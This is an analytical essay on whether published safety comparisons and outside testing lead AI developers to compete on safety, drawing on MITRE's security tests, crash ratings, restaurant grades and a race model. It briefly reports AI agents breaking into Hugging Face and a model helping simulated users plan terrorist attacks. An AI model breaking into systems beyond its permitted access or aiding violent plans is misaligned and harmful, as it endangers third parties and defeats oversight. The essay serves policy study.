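A good health plan could have reasons not to disclose its quality. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, found that unravelling, in which disclosure by the best plans pressures others to follow, led some plans to disclose but not all. Jung argues that some plans feared attracting sick, expensive members. AI companies might face a mild version of this problem. A chatbot known for handling mental health crises well would probably attract more people in crisis, and its developer would probably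 face more lawsuits when conversations went wrong.

### Why security companies left MITRE's test

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does a lot of work for the government, has tested security software since 2019. Each year its staff imitate known hacking groups and record what each product detects or blocks. Companies volunteer their products. Nearly all the big companies took part for a few years, but most of them then stopped. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) gives the participation figures.

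| Round | Companies | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Two-thirds of participants below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) counts 30 companies in 2023, but the trend is the same. The averages are not strictly comparable because MITRE picks different attackers each year. Even so, Techzine attributes the 2025 jump partly to weaker companies leaving, much as happened with the health plans.

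The companies that got the most attention for leaving MITRE's evaluations had done well in them. Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round after reporting 100% detection in the previous two. SentinelOne had detected 108 of 109 steps in 2022. Microsoft had used its MITRE result in marketing as recently as December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

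Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks gave nearly the same reason for leaving the MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations. In June 2025, Microsoft said that leaving would let it focus on its internal security programme and on new products (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*). SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks both announced their decisions on 12 September. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks said it was adjusting the focus of its engineering and testing resources.

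The explanation is believable because the test takes a lot of staff time, but these companies had found the time for years. Their calculation probably changed because customers remember old results, which the simple unravelling argument doesn't account for. If a company had a perfect score last year and skips the test this year, customers still credit it with something close to that score instead of grouping it with the other silent companies. The company saves staff time and avoids the risk of a worse result. Leaving alongside well-regarded companies also helps, because a buyer who sees that Microsoft is missing too is less likely to treat the absence as a bad sign.

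Participation fell from 19 companies in 2024 to 11 in 2025. One of the 11 was CrowdStrike, which had sat out the 2024 round, so at most ten of the 2024 participants stayed and at least nine left. The press mostly wrote about three of those departures, and the less famous companies left with much less publicity.

MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, accepted some of the blame. He told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE makes the test harder every year and may have gone too far, and that an annual forum where companies helped set the test's goals had lapsed. A product manager at another security company pointed to specific changes. In 2024 MITRE began counting how many alerts each product produced, which embarrassed companies whose products flood users with warnings, and in 2025 it added attacks on cloud services. Although these changes made the test more useful to buyers, they gave sellers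 less reason to take part.

MITRE sounded less concerned in public. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti attributed changes in participation to "the natural tempo of the program" and invited companies to join forums and advisory councils for 2026. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a fall of nearly two-thirds in three years. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, went further than Clancy and called the tests "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike still took part that year and advertised its 100% result.

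For 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council and promised a single scoring system with "no vendor-controlled results", according to MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026). Before that, it published data without ranking companies, and they picked the numbers that suited them. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reported that many security staff struggled to make sense of the results. Buyers who can't interpret a company's result also won't learn much from seeing that a company has none.

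Some of the companies have found another tester. SE Labs, a British firm, launched its PIVOT programme in September 2026, and Palo Alto Networks has joined, along with CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom. Palo Alto Networks' lack of spare engineers evidently didn't rule out all testing. SE Labs first ran a private pilot and used the companies' comments to refine the programme, with public results for everyone to come later. Starting with a private pilot lowers the risk of joining. A company unhappy with one tester can also move to another that consults it more, and AI developers have the same choice.

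### Which AI developers are missing

OpenAI and Anthropic appear in nearly every arrangement. The table also lists other developers and four schemes from 2026. Of these schemes, METR's pilot and the agreements with CAISI involve testing, while the White House Accord and the Paris Call are pledges.

| Developer | METR's pilot | Announced CAISI agreement by May | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
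| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Meta took part in METR's pilot but has no announced agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft has an announced agreement with CAISI but did not take part in the pilot. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing altogether would probably be missing from both.

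A "No" in this table also doesn't necessarily mean the company refused. The White House negotiated its Accord with American companies, so the absence of Mistral, which is French, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, isn't evidence of how they feel about testing. METR let companies leave its pilot silently, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI declined, left halfway through or never got an invitation. The unravelling argument only works if customers know that a silent company had the chance to speak, and in AI they usually don't know this.

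The Paris Call shows the same difficulty. French President Macron announced it on 9 November 2026 with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and all Chinese developers are not on the list. The list doesn't show which companies Macron asked, and others can still sign.

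Signing the Call commits a company to very little. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized the Call as weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. A pledge that demands little reveals less about a company than one that demands a lot, because a careless developer can sign it as easily as a careful one. Google's absence from the Call is therefore much weaker evidence about its safety than its participation in METR's pilot.

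Developers also choose which models to have examined and when to publish. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card (a safety report), saying it was not a frontier model, or one of the most capable. Two months later, Anthropic found in its tests that GPT-4.1 was among the models that most readily helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks. Limiting safety reports to the most capable models makes sense if the main worry is new dangerous abilities, but it leaves out older or cheaper models that have weak safeguards and may have many more users.

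Some developers publish safety reports late rather than not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety and performance document, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Businesses choosing a model at launch had no model card to read, and journalists who cover a launch rarely go back to report on documents published later.

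### Meta's public dissent

Meta has explained its position more openly than other companies that have stayed out. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) also reported that he argued companies already face "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe, and had not called for everyone else to do so first.

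In these remarks, Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown but not outside testing. He expects demand to push companies toward safety, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Demand can do that only if customers can tell which models are safe, and they can't learn this from a company's own account of a delay. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's faith in the market therefore has good reason to want more public testing.

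Zuckerberg may also have a legal reason to avoid joint projects, since a company that acts alone is harder to accuse of conspiring with its competitors. Constantin (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals now make an argument much like his.

Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a coordinated effort will fail if one party won't comply. This is a serious problem for a slowdown, because the company that keeps going gains on all the others. It is a smaller problem for testing. If four developers accept testing and a fifth refuses, the public still learns about four sets of models, and the fifth gains only the money and time it saved. The refusal does more damage if the company that refuses is the dangerous one, as the health plan evidence would lead us to expect.

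### Getting more developers to take part

Large buyers can push developers to take part by withholding business from those that stay silent. Xerox and other big American employers required or requested NCQA accreditation before signing a contract with an HMO. Jin cites interviews with 24 health plans in which managers ranked accreditation as their strongest incentive to improve quality. In the five-lab example, suppose testing costs 25 points and each silent lab loses 10 points' worth of business from buyers who insist on a test result. The lab with 50 now gets a net 25 if it joins and 20 if it stays silent, so it joins.

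Governments, banks and hospitals could make the same demand of AI developers. The approach works less well for chatbots that people use for free, because no single user has any bargaining power. Buyers also have to name a particular test, or a developer can satisfy them with whichever one it passed.

When outsiders test a model without the developer's consent, as in public leaderboards and CAISI's reports on Chinese models, the developer doesn't decide whether to take part. But this testing usually starts after release, and it can't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Developers of closed models can also make it harder by restricting accounts or forbidding certain uses in their terms of service.

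Another option is to keep failures private. AV-Comparatives (2026), which also tests security software, lists only the products it certifies and sends the others private feedback. A company worried about failing can enter without risking bad publicity, and may use the feedback to improve its product. But buyers can't tell a product that failed from one that never entered, so the only pressure to enter comes from wanting the certificate.

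An easier reform would be for testers to publish whom they invited and who declined, so that customers could draw conclusions from a developer's absence. Some companies might then refuse even to discuss joining, which is presumably why METR promised that they could withdraw from its pilot without this being made public. That concession was reasonable for a first attempt, but it makes less sense for an established programme that developers have other reasons to join.

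### Making testing compulsory

The European Union has gone furthest, though its rules leave developers some leeway. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

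OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Any developer of general-purpose models could sign the Code, so this is a much clearer case of refusal than Meta's absence from the Paris Call. But Meta objected to the whole Code, which also covers copyright and transparency, so its refusal doesn't show that it opposed outside evaluators in particular.

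In the United States, the main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a revised bill outlined in November would set a federal floor for AI legislation. Congress has not passed it. Hashim thought the prospects for any federal law within a few months were grim, though far from zero.

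Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework in October that would give the federal government a testing role (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The framework is a set of principles and is at an earlier stage than the House bill.

California may move faster than Illinois, where required audits will start in 2028. On 18 November, California released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that recommends mandatory safety standards, independent monitors inside AI companies and the power to order emergency shutdowns. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

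OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already pays for outside testing loses little when a law makes its competitors pay too. In the five-lab example, at a cost of 15, the top three labs take part anyway, so a law changes nothing for them. The other two would otherwise stay out and each get a credit of 20. Under the law, the lab with 30 nets 15 and the lab with 10 nets minus 5.

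There is a fair argument against compulsory testing in the same example. The law makes the two labs spend a combined 30 points so that customers can learn which lab scores 10 and which scores 30. If neither lab's product can do much harm, the money would be better spent elsewhere. A fixed cost is also hardest on small companies, which is a good reason to limit the requirement to large developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, or to the most capable models. But for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, finding the lab that scores 10 is worth far more than the cost of the test.

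A harder objection is that experienced evaluators are scarce, and a common legal deadline would make the shortage worse. Laws also change slowly. MITRE redesigned its test every year and still struggled to keep it useful, and a legislature that writes a particular test into law may be stuck with it long after every model can pass. A safer law would require independent testing and let a technical body choose and update the tests.

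Requiring developers to take part might also make them less open than they are now with CAISI. A company that faces penalties for a bad result has more reason to have its lawyers review every answer and to hand over only what the law requires. Regulators in other industries deal with this by separating routine testing from punishment, but that weakens the incentive to fix the problems found in testing.

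Participation may not need to be compulsory at every stage. Jin discusses a study of Los Angeles County, where inspectors gave restaurants hygiene grades. Some towns required restaurants to post their grade cards and others let them choose. Hygiene improved substantially in both, with little difference between them. Inspectors issued a grade either way, and diners could see whether a card was posted, so they probably took a missing card as a sign of a poor grade. An AI law could likewise require testing and a public list of tested models, but let developers decide whether to publish their scores. This would work only if customers checked the list, which is much easier to overlook than a card in a restaurant window.

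Requiring everyone to take part would not by itself make the results honest, as Gujarat's compulsory factory audits showed.

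## Whether comparison makes developers compete on safety

Suppose two AI labs are each deciding whether to do extra safety work before a release. The work costs 2 units of profit. Customers see the results of a shared test, and if only one lab has done the work, that lab takes business worth 3 units from the other. In each cell below, lab A's result comes first.

| | B does no extra work | B does the extra work |
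|---|---|---|
| **A does no extra work** | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| **A does the extra work** | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B does nothing, A should act, because it gains 1 instead of 0. If B acts, A should still act, because it loses 2 instead of 3. B faces the same choice, so both act. They then tie on the test, neither takes business from the other, and each has spent 2. Both labs would have made more money without the test, but everyone exposed to their models is safer.

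Whatever its rival does, a lab that does the safety work gains the reward for a better score minus the cost of the work, here 3 − 2 = 1. If a better score shifts business worth only 1, the work leaves each lab worse off by 1, so neither does it. The same happens if the reward is still 3 but the work delays the release and the delay costs another 2. A shared test therefore starts a safety race only if customers, or others with money, care enough about the result to cover the cost of both the work and the delay.

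Labs that tie also have no reason to go further unless the testers make the test harder. Two labs that foresee this would each save 2 by agreeing not to compete, which is a reason to be wary of standards that rivals write together.

### How crash ratings changed cars

The best-known published safety comparisons are of cars. Euro NCAP, a rating programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in 1997. It buys cars anonymously from dealers or, if a model isn't on sale yet, picks the individual cars itself, so a carmaker can pay for a test but can't prepare a special car for it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, also buys most of its cars from dealers. Carmakers therefore can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to take part, as AI developers often can.

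The Rover 100 got one star in Euro NCAP's first round of crash tests. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Carmakers complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection, but Volvo's S40 did so in July 1997. Volvo had designed the S40 before the ratings existed, so its score showed only that four stars were achievable. Renault's Laguna, which earned the first five stars in 2001, is better evidence that carmakers were responding to the ratings.

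Both programmes kept raising the standard. IIHS began with a frontal crash test in 1995 and added a side test in 2003 and a roof test in 2009. In 2012 it introduced a frontal test that strikes only the outer corner of the car, and just three of the first 11 cars tested got either of the top two grades. Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when it tested a barely changed Punto under the newer rules. Without these revisions, nearly every car would have had top marks, and carmakers would have had little reason to improve further. Carmakers sometimes strengthened only the part of the car that the test hit.

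People in cars with better safety ratings are more likely to survive a crash. IIHS calculates that drivers of cars with a good rating in its original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. For its side test, the difference is 70%. The Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall reported in 2010 that five-star Euro NCAP cars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points either way.

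These figures show that the tests measure something real, but not how much publishing the results changed the cars. Some of the fall in deaths would probably have happened anyway, because European law introduced its own frontal and side crash requirements in 1998 and careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars.

Among car safety tests, pedestrian protection is the closest match to AI. For about twelve years Euro NCAP gave it a separate star rating, and most cars did badly on it. Buyers will pay much more for a car that protects their own family than for one that protects a stranger. In 2009 Euro NCAP began folding pedestrian protection into a single overall rating with minimum requirements for each part, so a carmaker that wanted five stars had to protect pedestrians too.

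Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers, so a separate score for resisting requests about biological weapons may do little to change developers' behavior. An overall grade that required good results both on that and on protecting customers' data would give developers more reason to work on both, as long as customers use the grade.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

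In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing a grade card after every hygiene inspection, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The county had been inspecting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

Economists like this case because the change was sudden and the data were good. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection records with tax data on the sales of 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales did not change with its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to post the cards, sales rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales of about $260,000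 a year, an A brought in roughly $13,000 more than a B. A restaurant had a reason to improve from a B to an A if doing so cost less than the profit on the extra sales.

Jin and Leslie tried to separate the effect of the cards from the county's two changes to its scoring method. They estimated that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where posting the cards was compulsory, and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. The raw averages rose much more, from about 75 to 90.

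They also had to consider whether inspectors had simply become more generous now that a bad grade could hurt a business, so they looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and found a 20% fall. Politicians and health officials elsewhere often cited this figure when they introduced their own restaurant grades.

Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant grading reduced hospital admissions doesn't seem to hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, before Jin and Leslie's data began. Admissions had been falling since then. They also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, and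 it produced the same apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to the rest of the state, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible, and their argument is the stronger one. Admissions fell across ten counties covering 55,000 square miles, and in Jin and Leslie's model the fall appeared in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had visited most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single large egg ranch.

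Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales, so the evidence that customers responded to the cards still stands. But the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than lenient inspectors. Without those figures, that explanation is less certain.

After New York City later adopted restaurant grades, its Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of New York state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This is encouraging, but the Los Angeles estimate went wrong because it also compared one city with the rest of its state.

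The sales result is more useful for AI. A simple grade that people see just before they buy can change sales enough to matter to sellers, at least when buyers are protecting their own health.

Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fluctuate so much that even a real 20% effect would be difficult to detect in a randomised trial. Proving that AI ratings reduce harm would be even harder. Disasters caused by AI would be far rarer than food poisoning, so nobody could use them to check a rating in the same way.

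### When knowing a rival's ability makes a race less safe

In the payoff table, comparison helps because it shows customers which developer is safer. But it can also show developers which of them is ahead, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that knowing this can make them take more risks.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

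A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows the others' capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success. It prefers that chance to the leader winning. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety to 0.3, because the second team could then win only by dropping its safety to zero, where a disaster is certain.

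The winner's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead makes the winner more careful. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with the same 0.3 lead can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team is less desperate to stop it.

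Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, enmity = 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A higher μ means skill matters more and teams gain less by cutting safety. Risk is lowest in both columns when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway.

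A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner will have taken risks only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, which is why public information is worst in the first column. In the second column, the teams are all fairly weak and less hostile, and public information is safer than private information.

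More competitors make the problem worse when capabilities are public. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first column rises to 67%, because the gap between the best two teams is usually smaller.

The model leaves out nearly everything that produces the payoff table's result, since it has no customers who reward safety, no regulators and only one prize. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, while in practice some safeguards slow development very little and some make a product more useful. Its probabilities are therefore not forecasts for real labs. The argument about the leader's margin is still useful, because it assumes only that finishing first brings a large reward and that precautions take time.

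### Whether a shared test reveals too much

The warning from Armstrong and colleagues is about revealing capability. Publishing only how well safeguards resist attack doesn't show a rival how close it is to the front, so their argument gives no reason to keep those results secret. Tests of dangerous abilities can show this. Britain's AI Security Institute put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview less than three points apart on its hardest hacking tasks, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a near-tie is the worst thing for two rivals to discover.

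Developers probably learned little from that result, however, because they already compare each other's released models on public benchmarks within hours. In 2013, by contrast, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

The case for caution is stronger for models that a company uses only internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on races between AI firms, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. Outside evaluators can shorten that delay by publishing what they find. In its November report, for example, METR publicly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A rival that had thought it was level with Anthropic might have taken this as a reason to hurry.

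Secrecy also has a drawback, because governments and customers need to know what a model can do before they can decide which precautions it needs. One compromise is to publish the results on safeguards promptly and give officials the full results on dangerous abilities, but not publish the full results until the model is released, when rivals would learn about it anyway.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. The company hopes this will help developers agree on thresholds at which they must prove their safeguards before going further. Under such an agreement, a rival's progress could trigger precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' argument implies that the same numbers could make a close race more dangerous if there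 is no agreement.

### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has graded leading developers since December 2024. It says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so its grades are a fairly direct test of whether comparison works.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these are safety benchmarks that measure the models themselves. Most of the others concern company policies, research, public statements and incidents, and the Institute can't independently verify what companies say about themselves. The grades therefore depend more on expert judgment than on direct tests of the models. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and seven companies appear in each of the last three editions.

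| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of the seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

United Nations University lists lower grades for the first edition: C for Anthropic, D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D− for xAI and F for Meta. All five had improved by July 2025. Over the following year the average score of the seven companies rose by only 0.07, and most of the gains made between July and December 2025 had disappeared by summer 2026.

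Even these small changes are hard to interpret. The Institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents for the 2026 edition, and one reviewer was new. Reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator, so a change of 0.03 could easily come from the panel rather than the company.

Meta is the company most likely to have responded to the index. It rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more tests. But the Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

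xAI shows how little the index can do to a company that doesn't mind a bad grade. It stopped answering the Institute's survey in 2026 and fell to a failing score, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose customers can add safety controls of their own. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, but hardly explains why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

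Companies' clearest response so far has been to answer the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had taken part for the first time, and five also took part in 2026. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, said that taking part "shows that they care" and that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies. He may be right, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so it is one of the easiest ways for a company to improve its grade.

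One reviewer also worried about companies that advertise themselves as safer than their rivals when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the category that covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI. A developer can lead this ranking comfortably while falling far short of what the reviewers consider adequate.

### Less time for tests

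Developers in a close race have little time for safety tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days to test its most advanced models, where it had previously given them several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. In 2026, testers told Axios that short deadlines were common.

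Automation is a partial answer. A computer can run thousands of known attacks overnight, so a routine test that once took a month may need only a day. But people still need time to find new kinds of attack. If a tester has a 2% chance each day of discovering a particular serious flaw, the chance of finding it is about 6% in three days and about 70% in sixty days.

Published comparisons can reward developers for allowing less testing. If one lab gives testers three days and another gives them sixty, the testers will probably find fewer flaws in the first lab's model, which will make it look safer. Public rankings avoid this by running the same tests on every model. Evaluators who work by invitation could at least publish how many days they had, how many people worked on the test and which of their requests the developer refused.

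No one has shown that shared testing caused the shorter deadlines. Developers were already hurrying to release models before their rivals, and they also cut the time their own staff had for testing. A shared tester may still make the time pressure worse if several rivals launch in the same month and need the same few specialists. A minimum testing period for every developer would help, because no company would fall behind its rivals by observing it.

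### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies contain some of the clearest evidence of how they respond to each other. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, in April 2025, it added a provision that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to the provision. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge any adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

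OpenAI has a reasonable argument for relaxing its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, because a determined criminal will use the rival's. But this reasoning can also lower standards step by step. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could decide that stopping 80% is enough. A third company that also stopped 95% could then cite OpenAI and settle for 81%. Both OpenAI and the third company would have weakened their safeguards, though each would still be safer than the company it cited.

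A shared test could have two opposite effects. It would give OpenAI the solid evidence of a rival's weak safeguards that it needs to invoke the clause. It would also stop a developer from using rumours about competitors as an excuse, and let outsiders check whether its own safeguards were still stronger. On balance the test seems useful, because a developer that wants to cut corners can find a pretext without it. The better remedy is for the policy to set a fixed minimum for safeguards that applies whatever rivals do.

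The clause stayed in the framework beyond its first year. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the clause again in July. In August, OpenAI began rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might reach the highest risk level for hacking. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

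Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with what the Institute describes as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. The new position can be defended, because if only the most careful developer stops, the others carry on, and one of them may build the dangerous system with fewer precautions. But a promise to consider pausing gives the public very little to hold the company to.

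The Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. They warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's overall score on the index fell by only 0.01 between the editions before and after its change of policy, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B−. It got credit for detailed definitions of risk and for outside reviews, which may well deserve it. Still, the company gave up its most demanding safety promise and stayed at the top of the ranking. If the index is supposed to penalize such retreats, it failed to do so in this case.

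Shared testing probably did not cause these changes either. The companies were worried about losing a race to build more capable AI, and would have worried about this without a common tester. The episode does show that a public safety comparison was too weak to outweigh that worry.

### What led developers to spend more

OpenAI's most expensive recent safety measures followed an accident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it introduced new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That autumn, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had no promise of extra customers from a better ranking, so it more likely acted out of fear of another accident, lawsuits and government intervention.

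Specific repairs are easier to credit to outside testing. OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after CAISI reported them privately, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The fixes show that developers respond to information about their own models, but OpenAI would probably have made them even if CAISI had tested no other company. The improvements that OpenAI described after its 2025 exchange with Anthropic were mostly under way already.

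Nobody has yet measured whether publishing a comparison makes AI models safer. Comparing scores from before and after publication won't show this, because models also change for many other reasons. Jin and Leslie used a better method in Los Angeles, where restaurants got their first hygiene grade cards at different times. They compared the restaurants that had cards with those still waiting for them.

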